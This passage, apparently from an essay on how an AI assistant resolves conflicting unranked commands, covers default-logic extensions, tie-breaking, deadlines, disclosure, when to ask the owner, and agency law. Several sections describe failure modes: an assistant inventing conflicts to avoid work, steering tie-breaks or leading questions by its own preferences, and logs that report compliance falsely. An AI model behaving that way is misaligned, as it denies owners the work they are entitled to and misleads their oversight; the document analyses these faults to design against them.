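3. Require whatever follows from the commands that remain.

"Send it to Ann" and "send it to Bo" conflict and neither outranks the other, so the assistant drops both. It keeps the filing command, which conflicts with no other command. Nothing about the report follows from the filing command, so the assistant may send the report to nobody, which is Conee and Foot's answer.

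Horty's disjunctive account differs at step 2, because it discards a command only if some rival outranks it. The two commands are tied, so both remain, and the account requires what they have in common, which is sending the report to Ann or Bo.

One might try to rescue Brink's procedure by also letting the logical consequences of commands compete. This relies on a rule Goble calls inheritance, under which if you ought to do A, and A entails B, then you ought to do B. "Send it to Ann or Bo" follows from each command and conflicts with neither, so it has no rival and passes step 2.

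But this brings back the duty to sell the office furniture. "Send the report to Ann or sell the furniture" and "send the report to Bo or sell the furniture" qualify as duties for the same reason, and since the report can't go to both people, together they imply a duty to sell the furniture. To derive the disjunctive duty he needs without also deriving this one, Brink has to sort the commands into compatible sets before drawing any consequences, as Horty does.

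### From "one or the other" to an act

Even when the assistant has the disjunctive duty, it has to choose either Ann or Bo, because the courier needs a single address. Neither choice is in every extension.

Every instruction leaves some details open. "File a copy" doesn't specify the minute, but the assistant can file the copy at any minute today without breaking a command, whereas each way of sending the report breaks one.

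An assistant that performs only shared acts therefore can't fulfil all the requirements that the extensions share. It needs an exception that lets it perform one unshared act when only an unshared act can satisfy a shared requirement. If several unshared acts would satisfy the requirement, the skeptical policy doesn't determine which one to choose.

The exception is narrow. It doesn't let the assistant pay the invoice, because doing nothing satisfies "pay or don't pay". It also doesn't let the assistant send the report to Cy, because that would break both commands.

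### Waiting is also an act

In the invoice case, an assistant that leaves the payment question open doesn't pay. By midnight it has obeyed the budget command and broken the command to pay on the day of arrival. It has therefore acted as it would under E₂, in which it holds payment, even though its reasoning left both extensions open.

The outcome also depends on arrangements unrelated to the owner's priorities. Suppose the firm's bank pays this supplier automatically at six unless someone cancels. A skeptical assistant would then let the payment go through, whereas in a firm without automatic payment it would leave the invoice unpaid, even though both owners gave it the same commands and ranking. To see which command waiting favours, the builder can have the system predict what will be true at the deadline if it does nothing, and compare that with each extension.

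| Case | Result of doing nothing | Extension it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice, manual payment | unpaid at midnight | the one that holds payment |
| Invoice, automatic payment | paid at six | the one that pays |
| Ann and Bo | nobody has the report at five | neither |

Deadlines make this harder to see, because options can run out at different times. Suppose a courier needs one hour to reach Ann and two hours to reach Bo. Until three o'clock, both extensions are possible, and waiting does not affect which commands can be obeyed. Just after three, the report can no longer reach Bo in time, so ¬b becomes a fact. There is now only one extension, and it contains a. An assistant that repeats its skeptical reasoning then will conclude that it must send the report to Ann. It will report no conflict, even though it chose Ann only because Bo's office is further away.

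If the assistant doesn't repeat the reasoning, four o'clock also passes without a delivery. Both deliveries are then impossible, and recomputing gives a single extension with no demand about the report. The assistant has failed the owner twice, but its current list of duties doesn't record either failure.

So the system's deadline is three o'clock, when the first option lapses, not the five o'clock in the commands. To find it, the system can work out the latest time it could start each extension and still finish, then take the earliest of those times. Anything it does while waiting, such as looking for new information or asking the owner, has to fit in before then. Waiting longer rules out at least one extension, so it is a choice even if the designer doesn't call it one.

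Some steps towards one extension leave the other open. For example, the assistant can put the report in an envelope, or reserve a courier to Ann that it can cancel free of charge until two. A strict skeptical policy would forbid the reservation, since only one extension calls for it. A more useful rule allows any step after which the assistant can still complete every extension. This works only if the assistant can undo the step. It can cancel the courier, but if it has already told Ann that the report is on its way, it can't undo that. It must also remember to cancel, or the courier will deliver the report to Ann.

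Payment is harder to undo than non-payment. Getting money back after a transfer usually requires the supplier's cooperation, whereas the assistant can pay a held invoice tomorrow. Holding the invoice means it can no longer be paid "on the day it arrives", and may lose the owner a discount, but it keeps most of what the owner presumably cared about. With manual payment, the skeptical assistant makes the more cautious choice, but only by coincidence, because the skeptical policy takes no account of whether an action can be undone. With automatic payment, the same policy lets the money go. If the owner wants caution, the assistant has to cancel the transfer, which only one extension supports.

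### Conflicts as an excuse

A system that may set aside a command whenever it finds a conflict can avoid work by finding conflicts. For example, an owner who has told her assistant not to waste money and not to bother people has given it a possible reason to put off almost any purchase or phone call. The assistant could learn to do this without any intent to avoid work, if its developers trained it on complaints about things it did and nobody complained about things it left undone.

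With the exception for shared requirements, a conflict about how to do something doesn't suspend the duty to do it. Suppose the owner wants a tender submitted by Friday. One command prescribes template X for public clients, another prescribes template Y for building work, and this tender is for a public building. Both extensions include submitting the tender, so the assistant has to choose a template and submit it. Under the strict version of the policy, the assistant can't use either template, because neither is in both extensions, and the tender doesn't go out. This is a good reason not to build the strict version.

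The owner can also check whether a claimed conflict is real. The assistant should be able to show her the two commands, the fact that makes them incompatible, and how it looked for a way to satisfy both. If the firm has a photocopier and Ann and Bo would both accept a copy, there is no conflict over the report. The logic won't show this, because it starts from whatever facts the assistant supplies, including "only one copy can go out".

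This reply is weakest when one command says to do something and the other says not to do it. Doing nothing then satisfies the disjunctive duty, so an idle assistant violates none of the shared requirements. The assistant could escape a tedious job by interpreting a single prohibition as covering it. For example, "Don't waste money" covers the tender if the assistant decides that the firm is unlikely to win. That decision comes when someone turns the owner's words into rules, so a check of the finished rules will miss it. The owner, or someone acting for her, has to check how the assistant interpreted the prohibition.

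Some conflicts are also of the assistant's own making. If it has two one-hour jobs due at five and starts neither before four, it can finish only one. At noon there was a single extension, in which it did both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such conflicts self-imposed and gives the example of someone who makes two promises knowing that they conflict. Donagan thought that such cases reveal no deep flaw in a moral theory, since the agent caused the trouble by breaking the theory's rules. Thomas Hill insisted that a moral theory must still cover how to act rightly from that point on. Both views can hold here. At four the assistant should do one of the jobs, and the owner can fairly blame it for missing the other, but only if its log shows when the conflict began.

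The log should also keep the commands that the assistant set aside. Parent describes the drowning effect, in which an obligation disappears from a formal system and nobody can check whether it was met. In a related example, the rules for a cottage forbid a fence but require any fence to be white. If the ban disappears once a fence is standing, the system can no longer register a violation.

The invoice can be lost in the same way. On the first of next month the budget is full again, so the command to pay nothing no longer applies. But the other command, taken literally, was to pay on the day the invoice arrived, and that day has passed, so no command now requires the assistant to pay. Unless it has kept a note that it held this payment because of a conflict, the supplier may never get the money, although the owner wanted at most a delay.

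## When may a system pick one extension?

The assistant must give the only signed copy of the report to either Ann or Bo, so it has to perform an act that only one extension contains. Under the choice policy, it goes further and carries out one whole extension in every tie.

An assistant that carries out a whole extension leaves a triggered command undone only where obeying it would clash with the facts or with what the assistant has already done. It therefore doesn't break two commands when it could have obeyed one. Reiter thought of default reasoning this way, with a reasoner that settles on one extension and works within it until new evidence forces a change. Horty also calls the policy sensible, and his only difficulty with it is about what follows from a set of rules. An assistant with a courier at the door has to act, and it does no harm if another owner's assistant, given the same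 commands, would have sent the report to the other person.

### Picking and choosing

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing from picking. We choose among alternatives when what we take is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them", a definition the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes in *Cass Sunstein: Picking vs. Choosing*. We pick when our preferences are symmetrical, as when a shopper takes one of two identical cans of soup. Sunstein adds that picking is easier than choosing, and that government officials sometimes do well to pick.

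The assistant acts for its owner, as officials act for other people, so her preferences are the ones that have to be symmetrical. A missing ranking doesn't show that they are, because she may have a preference she hasn't stated. If two commands name two shops that sell the same paper at the same price, she almost certainly doesn't mind which one the assistant uses. But if Ann is her lawyer and Bo is her accountant, she might say at once that Ann needs the report more, in which case an assistant that picks is guessing at a preference she already has.

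The owner might also find the question hard. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) calls situations "Hard Cases" when reasons support each option but don't settle which to choose. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, describe the philosopher Ruth Chang's example of a person torn between becoming a trapeze artist and becoming a philosopher. Chang thinks it would be a mistake to simply pick a career. The person can go over the reasons again or, if they really don't settle the choice, commit to something like a secret love of sequins and make it her reason. An assistant can't make that commitment for the owner, since it has to be hers.

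The size of the decision matters too. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit argues that standard decision theory suits middle-sized decisions, and that very small and very big ones need separate treatment. Picking belongs with the small ones. A tie means only that the commands are unranked, which can happen with the sale of a building as well as with a box of paper, so an assistant has to judge the size of the decision from something other than the commands' form.

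### Ways of selecting

*Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone, 2014) lists four things people do when the reasons they know of don't single out an option: picking, randomizing, deferring and judging. For an assistant, deferring would usually mean asking the owner. The other three leave the decision with the assistant, which then needs some procedure for making it.

Software that classifies pictures has long needed tie-breaking procedures. Swanepoel and Corks describe systems in which several neural networks vote on whether a photo shows a dog or a cat. Some early systems returned an error when the vote tied, but critics objected, and designers now build in tie-breakers. The software may favour the animal that appeared more often in its training pictures, or compare the networks' average confidence. If the tie remains, it may choose at random or, for a repeatable result, follow the network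 with the lowest index number.

The frequency of dogs is useful evidence about an ambiguous photo because the photo does show one animal or the other. The nearest equivalent for commands is evidence about the owner, such as how she settled a similar conflict last year. An assistant that relies on such evidence is trying to choose as she would, while one that selects an extension by index number is picking arbitrarily.

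A fixed rule for picking is easy to predict and check, but it favours the same side every time, and people can exploit it. If the assistant can afford only one of two invoices and always pays the supplier whose name comes first alphabetically, a supplier has a reason to change its name. A random draw treats both sides alike and is harder to exploit, but nobody can tell afterwards whether the assistant made the draw unless it kept a record.

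### A tie-breaker is a further ranking

Many systems use rules that sound less arbitrary, such as preferring the latest command, the more specific one, or the more cautious one. Each of these rules ranks commands that the owner left unranked. *Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic* (Young, Modgil and Rodrigues, 2015) gives recency and specificity as examples of what priorities between defaults can express. Some software requires a ranking from the start, such as the reasoner in *Borhan* (Shahbazi, Khojasteh and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2023), which gives every rule a fixed number as its rank. This leaves a single extension in most cases. Numbers can represent two rules as equal but not as incomparable, so whoever assigns the numbers has to settle comparisons that the owner may never have made.

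Under Brewka's method, picking an extension amounts to completing the owner's ranking, and even a coin toss can complete it for one occasion.

Filling the gaps in a ranking one pair at a time can create a cycle. Suppose the owner says on Monday to send the report to Ann, on Tuesday to send it to Cy, and on Wednesday to send it to Bo, adding that Ann takes priority over Bo. If the later command prevails wherever she has given no ranking, Cy beats Ann and Bo beats Cy. But Ann beats Bo under her ranking, so every command loses to another.

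The assistant can repair this in two natural ways. It can build the list from the top, each time taking the latest command that has no unlisted command above it in the owner's ranking, which gives Cy, Ann, Bo. Or it can build the list from the bottom, each time taking the earliest command that has no unlisted command below it, which gives Ann, Bo, Cy from top to bottom. Both lists are consistent with what the owner said and favour later commands where possible, but the first sends the report to Cy and the second sends it to Ann.

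Two tie-breakers can also disagree about a single pair of commands. In March the owner writes, "Pay the printer's invoices on the day they arrive." In June she writes, "Hold every invoice for a week." An invoice then arrives from the printer. The June command is later, so recency favours holding the invoice. The March command is more specific, since it covers only the printer's invoices, so specificity favours paying. A legal maxim for this clash is that a later general law does not repeal an earlier specific one. The maxim is a presumption about what the lawmaker meant. It fits the owner if she forgot about the printer in June, but not if she wrote the June message because cash was short.

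Caution would usually favour holding the invoice, since the assistant can still pay it tomorrow. If the printer stops work over late payments, however, paying is the cautious course. Unlike recency, caution ranks the two commands differently as circumstances change. A system that uses several tie-breakers also needs a ranking of the tie-breakers, which somebody has to supply.

### How BOID agents select

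BOID, an agent design named for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, keeps a set of default rules for each of the four. In *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001), the agent applies these sets in a fixed order. An agent that applies obligations before desires is "social", and one that does the reverse is "selfish". *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) defines an agent's type by how it resolves conflicts between these rules.

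The order of the sets can't settle a conflict between two obligations, so the agent works out several extensions. A separate component selects one and passes it to a planner. If the planner finds no workable plan, the component sends the next-best extension.

BOID completes the extensions before it selects one, and Broersen and colleagues explain why with an example from earlier work. Al has to do one task for Bob and another for Chris but can't do both, and he must tell Bob if he doesn't intend to do Bob's. Leaving Bob's task undone may matter little in itself, but Al will seem unreliable if he doesn't tell Bob. Comparing only the two tasks would leave out the duty to tell him. The same problem arises with the report if the owner has also said to phone Bo whenever something he expects won't reach him. The commands to send it to Ann and to Bo are still tied, but the extension that sends it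 to Ann now also requires a phone call, and Bo may think the firm unreliable if nobody calls him.

Broersen and colleagues list six strategies for selecting an extension. Most of them can't decide between Ann and Bo:

| Strategy | Result for Ann and Bo |
|---|---|
| Select at random | either |
| Select the beliefs first, then the desires | none, since the beliefs are the same in both |
| Choose desires so as to minimise conflicts between beliefs | none, since no beliefs conflict |
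| Select maximal or minimal extensions | none, since neither extension contains the other |
| Select the extension with more beliefs, or more desires | depends on which other rules someone has written |
| Select the extension that overlaps most with the others | none, since two extensions overlap each other equally |

Broersen and colleagues acknowledge that all six methods have drawbacks, but point out that the agent must choose something in order to act. They leave better methods to later research. Their own prototype settles conflicts within a set by applying the rules in the order the programmer listed them.

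They also mention a way to avoid picking an extension. If you asked your daughter to turn off the porch light but last saw it on, you can go and look. Similarly, a system with conflicting commands can ask its owner.

### Two folders

So far each tie has come up once. Now suppose one standing command is to keep all the firm's records in folder A, and another is to keep them all in folder B. Neither command outranks the other, the assistant must not make duplicates, and one new record arrives each day.

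An assistant that tosses a coin every morning does nothing wrong on any one day, since it always obeys one of the two commands. But the chance that the first n records all land in the same folder is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1 in 16 for five records and about 1 in 500,000 for twenty. The assistant will almost certainly end up with records in both folders, having obeyed neither command. The owner wanted to find everything in one place, which she could have done if the assistant had kept to either folder.

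Whether the logic detects a scattered archive depends on how the commands are written. If each command is a single demand about all the records, there are two extensions at the outset, one with everything in A and one with everything in B, and a scattered archive matches neither. If each command is a rule about any single record, n records give 2ⁿ extensions, and every way of dividing the records between A and B is one of them. A system built on the second reading will therefore log full compliance even when the records are scattered.

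On the first day the folders are on a par, so the assistant may pick A. On the second day the commands are still unranked, but another record in A leaves one command fully obeyed, while a record in B breaks both unless the assistant moves something. In Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's terms, the assistant picks A on the first day, and from then on the commands themselves give it a reason to choose A. It should keep to its pick until the owner revises it.

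BOID already has part of the mechanism, because the extension that the agent selects in one round becomes its prior intentions in the next. In a "stable" agent, prior intentions override obligations, so it keeps using A. An "open-minded" agent that applies obligations first faces the same tie every morning and has to choose again. But the stable agent holds to its intentions more firmly than an owner would want. If it intends to go to the cinema and then has an obligation to visit its mother, it goes to the cinema unless something makes it reconsider. An assistant like that might keep using A after its owner had told it that B matters more.

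The assistant can avoid both faults by storing its pick as a ranking of A over B that applies only while the owner's commands leave the two tied. If she ranks B higher or withdraws the command about A, the stored ranking stops applying. The assistant should then file new records in B and move the old ones there, since she asked for all of them to be in one place. If folder A is only unavailable for a day, the assistant can save that day's record elsewhere and move it to A later.

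A stored pick works only if every copy of the assistant can read it. If one copy runs in the office and another on the owner's phone, each may pick once and keep to its pick, yet the records could still end up in two places. A fixed rule, such as following the command that the owner entered first, avoids this without shared memory, which is its main advantage over a random draw. The rule must not depend on anything that changes from day to day. A rule to use the emptier folder, for example, would send the records to A and B in turn.

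The argument doesn't extend to every standing conflict. Suppose the firm produces a single copy of a new report each month, and the assistant is commanded both to send it to Ann and to send it to Bo. Sending Ann the January report doesn't make it better to send her the February one. The assistant breaks one command each month whether it always sends the report to Ann or alternates, and the owner may well prefer that it alternate. She might still want a settled pattern to plan around, but that is a weaker reason than the one for the folders.

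### Whose preferences decide?

One objection to picking is that the system can decide by its own preferences while appearing only to obey. Swanepoel and Corks describe a hiring manager who has two perfectly matched candidates and takes one's membership of a debate club as her reason to hire him. They regard this as agency exercised to the fullest, and they argue that current AI systems can't do it. In an assistant acting on someone else's behalf, it would be a fault. The manager's company may have no use for debaters, yet her preference for them determined whom it hired.

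The same thing can happen in BOID. A social agent applies its obligations before its desires. But if two conflicting obligations rank equally and the agent selects the extension containing more desires, its desires determine which obligation it breaks, even though it still counts as a social agent.

A designer can avoid leaving the selection to the system. The owner can set the tie-breaking rule in advance, or the assistant can use a random draw from a separate program. The owner can also check the results. If 20 unrelated ties were each between an easier and a harder option, a fair draw would pick the easier one 16 or more times in only about 0.6 per cent of cases, so a record like that would need explaining.

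This check is weakest for the picks that stay in effect longest. A system that keeps its pick about the folders decides once and repeats that choice two hundred times, so the log holds only one piece of evidence about bias. A fixed rule can also reflect the preferences of whoever wrote it, for example if the assistant's vendor makes "use our payment service" the tie-breaker. A random draw is also unfair if the assistant lists the options and leaves one out.

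Still, the objection applies to waiting as well as picking, since an assistant that waits may have foreseen the outcome. A rule that the owner can read in advance gives the assistant less room to steer the outcome.

Some selections are hard to classify. *The Act of Choice* argues that choosing differs from random picking because people often use their own abilities to choose, even when they can't judge which option is best. An assistant that has read years of its owner's letters may likewise lean towards Ann without being able to give a reason. The lean could be good evidence of what the owner wants or a quirk of the system, and the owner can't tell which from one case. If the assistant acts on the lean, it should tell her so and not present the result as an application of her commands.

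### What disclosure can repair

Picking one extension also hides the conflict from the owner. She sees records arriving in A every day, and nothing looks wrong. She may not remember that she also asked for B, or she may look in B, find it empty and conclude that the firm has no records. An assistant that left the records unfiled would serve her worse in most ways, but she would notice that something was wrong.

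The assistant can tell her about the conflict. A useful message also covers what the assistant did, how it chose that course and how she can change it. For example: "You asked me to keep all records in A and also to keep them all in B. I've started with A because you entered that command first. Tell me if you'd prefer B." Software can store the necessary information with little overhead. Borhan stores each conclusion's rank and justifications and can report the path to it. But the path to "file in A" includes only the command the system applied, so a designer who wants a message like this one must also record the one it didn't apply.

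Keeping a pick makes disclosure easier, because the owner needs only one message. If the assistant picks again every morning, it has to send a message every morning, and she will soon stop reading them. The assistant should send the message with the first record, when she can reverse the pick by moving one file. A late message leaves her with a different decision, even if the assistant can undo the pick. After two hundred records, she may accept A just to avoid the trouble of switching, although she would have chosen B at the start.

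Once she knows, she can rank the commands, have the records moved and check whether the assistant's tie-breaker suits her. She can also repair things with other people, for instance by explaining to Bo why the report went to Ann. If she never opens the message, her silence isn't approval, and the choice is still the assistant's.

Disclosure can't undo the wrong person's reading of a report, recover money that a supplier refuses to return, or give her back the decision. If Ann and Bo are on opposite sides of a lawsuit, a complete and honest explanation at six o'clock of why the report went to Bo at three is of little use to her. Answering a message before the courier left would have taken her a minute, if she was there to answer it.

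## When should a system ask before acting?

A question takes a minute of the owner's attention, and she may not answer it in time. But by asking, the assistant may learn which extension she wants before it carries out the wrong one. In the 1960s, Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Ronald Howard gave decision theory a way to weigh this benefit against the drawbacks. They valued information by how much it improves the decision that follows, so an answer that wouldn't change what the assistant does has no value.

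### What an answer is worth

In the invoice case, suppose the assistant estimates from the owner's past decisions that she wants it to pay with probability 0.6. If it pays and she wanted it to hold, she loses 100, because the firm goes overdrawn and the supplier won't return the money. If it holds and she wanted it to pay, she loses 20 through a late fee. The expected losses are

- paying: 0.4 × 100 = 40
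- holding: 0.6 × 20 = 12

She probably wants payment, but holding is still better, because an assistant that follows her more likely wish loses her 28 more on average.

If the assistant asks, and she always answers correctly before the deadline, it makes neither mistake. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the burden on her is less than 12, on the same scale as the losses. Asking helps only when she says "pay", because if she says "hold", the assistant does what it would have done anyway.

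She may not see the message until tomorrow. If she answers in time with probability q, and the assistant otherwise holds, the limit falls to 12q. If her answer settles n invoices of this kind, the limit is 12qn. Suppose q is 1/2 and a question costs her 8. Asking isn't worth it for one invoice, where the limit is 6, but it is for ten, where the limit is 60.

These limits depend on several assumptions. The table shows what happens to the first one, 12, when the assumptions change.

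| Change | Ask if the question costs less than |
|---|---|
| One answer in ten is wrong | 6.8 |
| A held invoice can go out tomorrow for a loss of only 5 | 3 |
| The bank pays automatically at six unless the assistant cancels, and she answers in time 80 per cent of the time | 4 |

In the first row, acting on a mistaken "pay" adds 0.4 × 0.1 × 100 = 4 to the expected loss, and acting on a mistaken "hold" adds 0.6 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.2. Asking therefore reduces the expected loss from 12 to 5.2. If more than about 23 per cent of her answers are wrong, the assistant should hold even when she says "pay", so it has no reason to ask.

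In the last row, the payment goes out if she doesn't answer. If the assistant asks and just waits, an unanswered question therefore has an expected loss of 40 instead of 12. Asking is then better than cancelling immediately only if the chance that she answers in time is above 70 per cent. The assistant does better to cancel first and then ask, as long as it can still make the payment that day.

The formula 12qn assumes that she has the same wish about all n invoices and that a late answer is useless. But an answer that comes too late for today's invoice can still settle the other n − 1. If she always answers eventually, the limit is 12(q + n − 1), which is 114 for ten invoices and q = 0.5. If she would notice the first unpaid invoice and correct the assistant unprompted, though, asking doesn't help with the later ones.

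Holding is the better act until the probability that she wants payment reaches 5/6, and up to that point the question becomes more valuable as that probability rises. It is worth 10 at a probability of 0.5, 12 at 0.6 and almost 17 at 5/6, and then its value falls to zero as the probability approaches 1. An assistant that decides whether to ask by how unsure it is of her wishes would ask most readily at 0.5, although the answer is worth more at 5/6, where paying and holding are equally risky.

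The owner's commands contain none of these numbers, so someone has to estimate them, but rough estimates are often enough. If the probability is between 0.4 and 0.8, the assistant should hold, and the question is worth between 8 and 16. If the burden of a question on her is about 5, the assistant should ask without refining the estimates.

### What should trigger a question?

A skeptical assistant should ask if the conclusions shared by all the extensions don't determine its next action before the deadline, which is when the first option expires. It files the copy of the invoice without asking, but it asks about the payment. It also asks before three o'clock whether to send the report to Ann or Bo.

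This trigger needs no probabilities or costs, so it is easy to build and check, but it also leads to unnecessary questions. For instance, the assistant would ask its owner to choose between the two shops that sell the same paper at the same price, and she won't appreciate being asked.

The trigger doesn't settle how early to ask, either. Asking at nine in the morning leaves plenty of time for a reply, but the conflict may disappear before it matters, for instance because the supplier withdraws the invoice. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of that by noon, a timely answer is worth 12, each question subtracts 4, and she replies in time to 90 per cent of messages she gets at nine. Asking at nine is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 12 − 4, or about 3.6. Waiting until noon and asking only if the conflict remains is worth 0.7 × (12q − 4), where q is the chance that she answers a noon message in time. That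 is 3.9 if q is 80 per cent and 2.2 if q is 60 per cent. So the better time to ask depends mostly on whether she will be in meetings all afternoon.

An assistant that picks an extension has no trouble with the paper, since it just picks a shop. It should ask when a wrong pick would cost the owner a lot, when she can't undo it, or when the conflict will recur. Each of these raises the value of the answer:

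- *Stakes.* The two losses don't have to differ from each other. If Ann and Bo are on opposite sides of a lawsuit, sending the report to the wrong one might cost 1,000 either way, and at even odds the answer is worth 500.
- *Reversibility.* If she can correct a pick cheaply, the assistant can act, tell her and let her correct it, and the question adds little.
- *Recurrence.* Putting one record in the wrong folder costs her a minute, but the assistant will file two hundred of them.

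Reversibility and recurrence can favor different answers about whether to ask, because the folder choice is easy to undo at first but gets harder later. If the assistant is going to ask about the folders, it should ask on the first day.

Both policies require detecting the conflict, which a system can't do from a single extension. It can use the credulous consequences instead, checking for each command whether some extension contains what the command demands and another contains the opposite. For the invoice, it finds both "pay" and "don't pay". For the report, it finds both "send it to Bo" and "don't send it to Bo". No command forbids sending the report to Bo, but there is only one copy, and in one extension it goes to Ann.

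If all the commands are normal defaults, this check detects every case with more than one extension. For any two different extensions, some command is carried out in one and blocked in the other, and a normal default is blocked only when the extension contains the opposite of what the default demands. But the check has to use the whole demand. Suppose one command is to invite Dan or Eve and another is to invite neither. The extension that follows the first command contains "Dan or Eve" but neither name alone, so a system that looks only for single acts and their opposites misses the conflict.

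The alarm also goes off for the two paper shops. It signals that the system could ask a question, but the system still has to decide whether to ask.

### Which question?

Suppose the owner's commands conflict in three independent ways: pay the invoice or hold it, send the report to Ann or Bo, and keep the records in folder A or folder B. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 extensions. If an assistant showed her all eight and asked which one she wants, she would have to read a long list to make three decisions, two of which may not be urgent.

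The assistant's next act is to book the courier. The report goes to Ann in four of the eight extensions and to Bo in the other four. Within each group, the extensions differ only on the invoice and the folders, so for now the assistant only needs to ask "Ann or Bo?" In general, the assistant can group the extensions by the next act they require and ask only about the difference between the groups. If every extension requires the same next act, it doesn't need to ask anything yet.

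A system can also choose the question whose answer would give it the most information. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) measures a question's usefulness by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's true goal. In the three conflicts, this method can choose the wrong question. If the owner is equally likely to prefer either folder, the folder question yields one bit of information. The payment question yields slightly less, 0.97 bits, because the assistant already leans towards one answer. A system that maximises information will therefore ask about the folders first, even if the wrong folder wastes one minute and a wrong payment wastes 100.

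A system has good reason to ask about more than its next act, because each interruption takes a fixed amount of the owner's effort. Suppose stopping to read a message takes 6 units of effort and answering each question takes 1. A folder question worth 4 units doesn't justify its own message, which would take 7. But if the assistant is already writing to her about the invoice, adding the folder question takes only 1 more.

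### One case or a ranking

The assistant can ask about the current invoice: "Should I pay this one today, although the budget has run out?" Or it can ask for a ranking: "When an invoice arrives after the budget has run out, which of your two commands should take priority?"

An answer about the case adds a one-off command to the formal record that ranks above the other two. An answer about the ranking adds a priority between those two, which leaves one extension in every later case of the same kind. This is why 12qn includes the factor n, and it makes the ranking question look much more useful.

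But the owner usually has one example in mind when she answers. If she is looking at an electricity bill, she may say "payment comes first" and be unhappy when the assistant later empties the account to pay for stationery. With the numbers above, the new ranking saves her 20 on each invoice she would want paid and costs her 100 on each one she would want held. So "payment first" does better than holding everything only if it matches her wishes for more than five invoices in six. "Hold first" carries no such risk, because the assistant would have held the invoices anyway.

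The assistant would do better to ask about the case and let her choose whether her answer applies to this invoice, all electricity bills, or every invoice. It should not work out a ranking on its own from one answer, but it can propose a ranking after she has given the same answer several times.

A ranking can also order pairs of commands she wasn't thinking about, because priorities are transitive. Suppose she has already ranked "pay the lawyer's fees at once" above the general payment command. If she now ranks the payment command above the budget limit, the command to pay the lawyer also outranks the budget limit. The assistant can list these consequences when it confirms the ranking.

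Some owners will be unable to say which command ranks higher because they have no settled way to compare the two, but they may still know at once what to do about this invoice.

### Too many questions, and leading ones

If an assistant asks too often, its owner starts to skim its messages, and q, the share she answers in time, goes down. If trivial questions reduce q from 90 per cent to 30 per cent, the value of the invoice question drops from 10.8 to 3.6, and so does the value of every later question like it. The assistant should count this loss, as well as the minutes she spends answering, when it decides whether to ask about paper shops.

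Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested what happens when a language-model agent asks a fixed number of questions before it acts. Results improved with the first few questions, then got worse as the penalty for asking more exceeded the benefit. The penalty was the same for every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. They also want users to be able to decline a question or tell the agent to go ahead without an answer.

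How the assistant words a question matters as much as how often it asks, because busy people tend to approve whatever they see. Suppose the assistant writes, "The budget has run out, so I'll hold this invoice. OK?" and the owner approves without thinking with probability s, and otherwise answers correctly. The question is then worth 12(1 − s), since a thoughtless approval leaves her where she would have been without the question. If the assistant instead proposes to pay, a thoughtless approval does more harm, and the question is worth 12 − 40s. Once s is above 0.3, not asking is better. If the assistant has to propose an act, it should choose the one with the smaller expected loss.

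Leading questions also let the assistant's own preferences influence the decision again. An assistant that drafts the question, chooses the order of the options and describes the consequences can steer the owner towards one extension, and the log will record the decision as hers.

Confirmation can be useless even when the person takes it seriously. The UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) concerned a woman who sent £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates in two payments because fraudsters had convinced her and her husband that their savings were at risk. Before each transfer, the bank phoned her to check that she had requested it and wanted to proceed. She said yes both times because she believed the fraudsters' story, so her answers were the same as they would have been for a sound payment.

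A question is useful only if the owner would answer it differently depending on what she wants. If her assistant asks, "Do you still want me to follow your payment rules?", she will say yes whether she wants it to pay this invoice or hold it. The assistant could instead write: "This invoice arrived after the budget ran out. You've told me to pay on arrival and to pay nothing once the budget is gone. If I pay, I probably can't get the money back, and if I hold it, there's a late fee. Should I pay it, hold it, or do something else? If I haven't heard from you by five, I'll hold it."

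"Or something else" covers cases where neither command gives her what she wants. She might want to pay half now or ask the supplier for another week.

### What the law expects of human agents

Courts have long had to decide whether someone acting for another person should have checked before acting. The usual starting point in English law is *Ireland v Livingston* (1872). A merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius and told them that 50 tons more or less didn't matter. They shipped about 400 tons, and he refused it. The House of Lords found for the agents because his order was ambiguous and they had interpreted it reasonably.

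*Kinnear v. Powell*, a New York case, cites *Ireland v Livingston* for the rule that a principal can't disown the result if an agent in good faith adopts a permissible reading of ambiguous language. In 1935, the Supreme Court of Colorado held that the principal must bear any loss from a reasonable misreading.

Without a condition that later courts added, an agent would have little legal reason to ask. In *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), the second of two cases between these banks, a buyer of cloves had used a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the required documents. The Court of Appeal ruled for the bank that had paid the seller's side. According to a summary of the case, it did so because the issuing bank had represented that it would reimburse the paying bank.

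The case is better known for a remark by Lord Justice Robert Goff, which the UK Supreme Court quoted in 2023. He thought it understandable that an agent expects to act on instructions without further inquiry. But if the ambiguity is obvious from the document itself, it may well be right for the agent to have the instructions clarified "if time permits", especially with modern communications. The Supreme Court treated this as part of acting reasonably. It also cited a case from the 1920s in which a customer had telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque, giving the right payee and amount but the wrong number. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have checked with him. The House of Lords didn't question that duty but found that the bank hadn't breached it.

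The Arizona Court of Appeals (1970) went further and held that a title company, faced with an ambiguity, had a duty to call its principal. It relied on the Restatement (Second) of Agency, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. Under that text, an agent who misreads an instruction is protected only if he has no notice of the facts that make it ambiguous. If he ought to realise that there may be conflicting interpretations, "ordinarily he is not authorized to act" until he gets more definite instructions.

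The Restatement (Third) replaced this with a more general standard in § 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025). An agent may take the actions that the principal has designated or implied, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent must interpret the principal as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty. The section doesn't mention asking, but one could argue that a reasonable and loyal agent who sees two equally good readings would ask, which would bring back much of the older rule.

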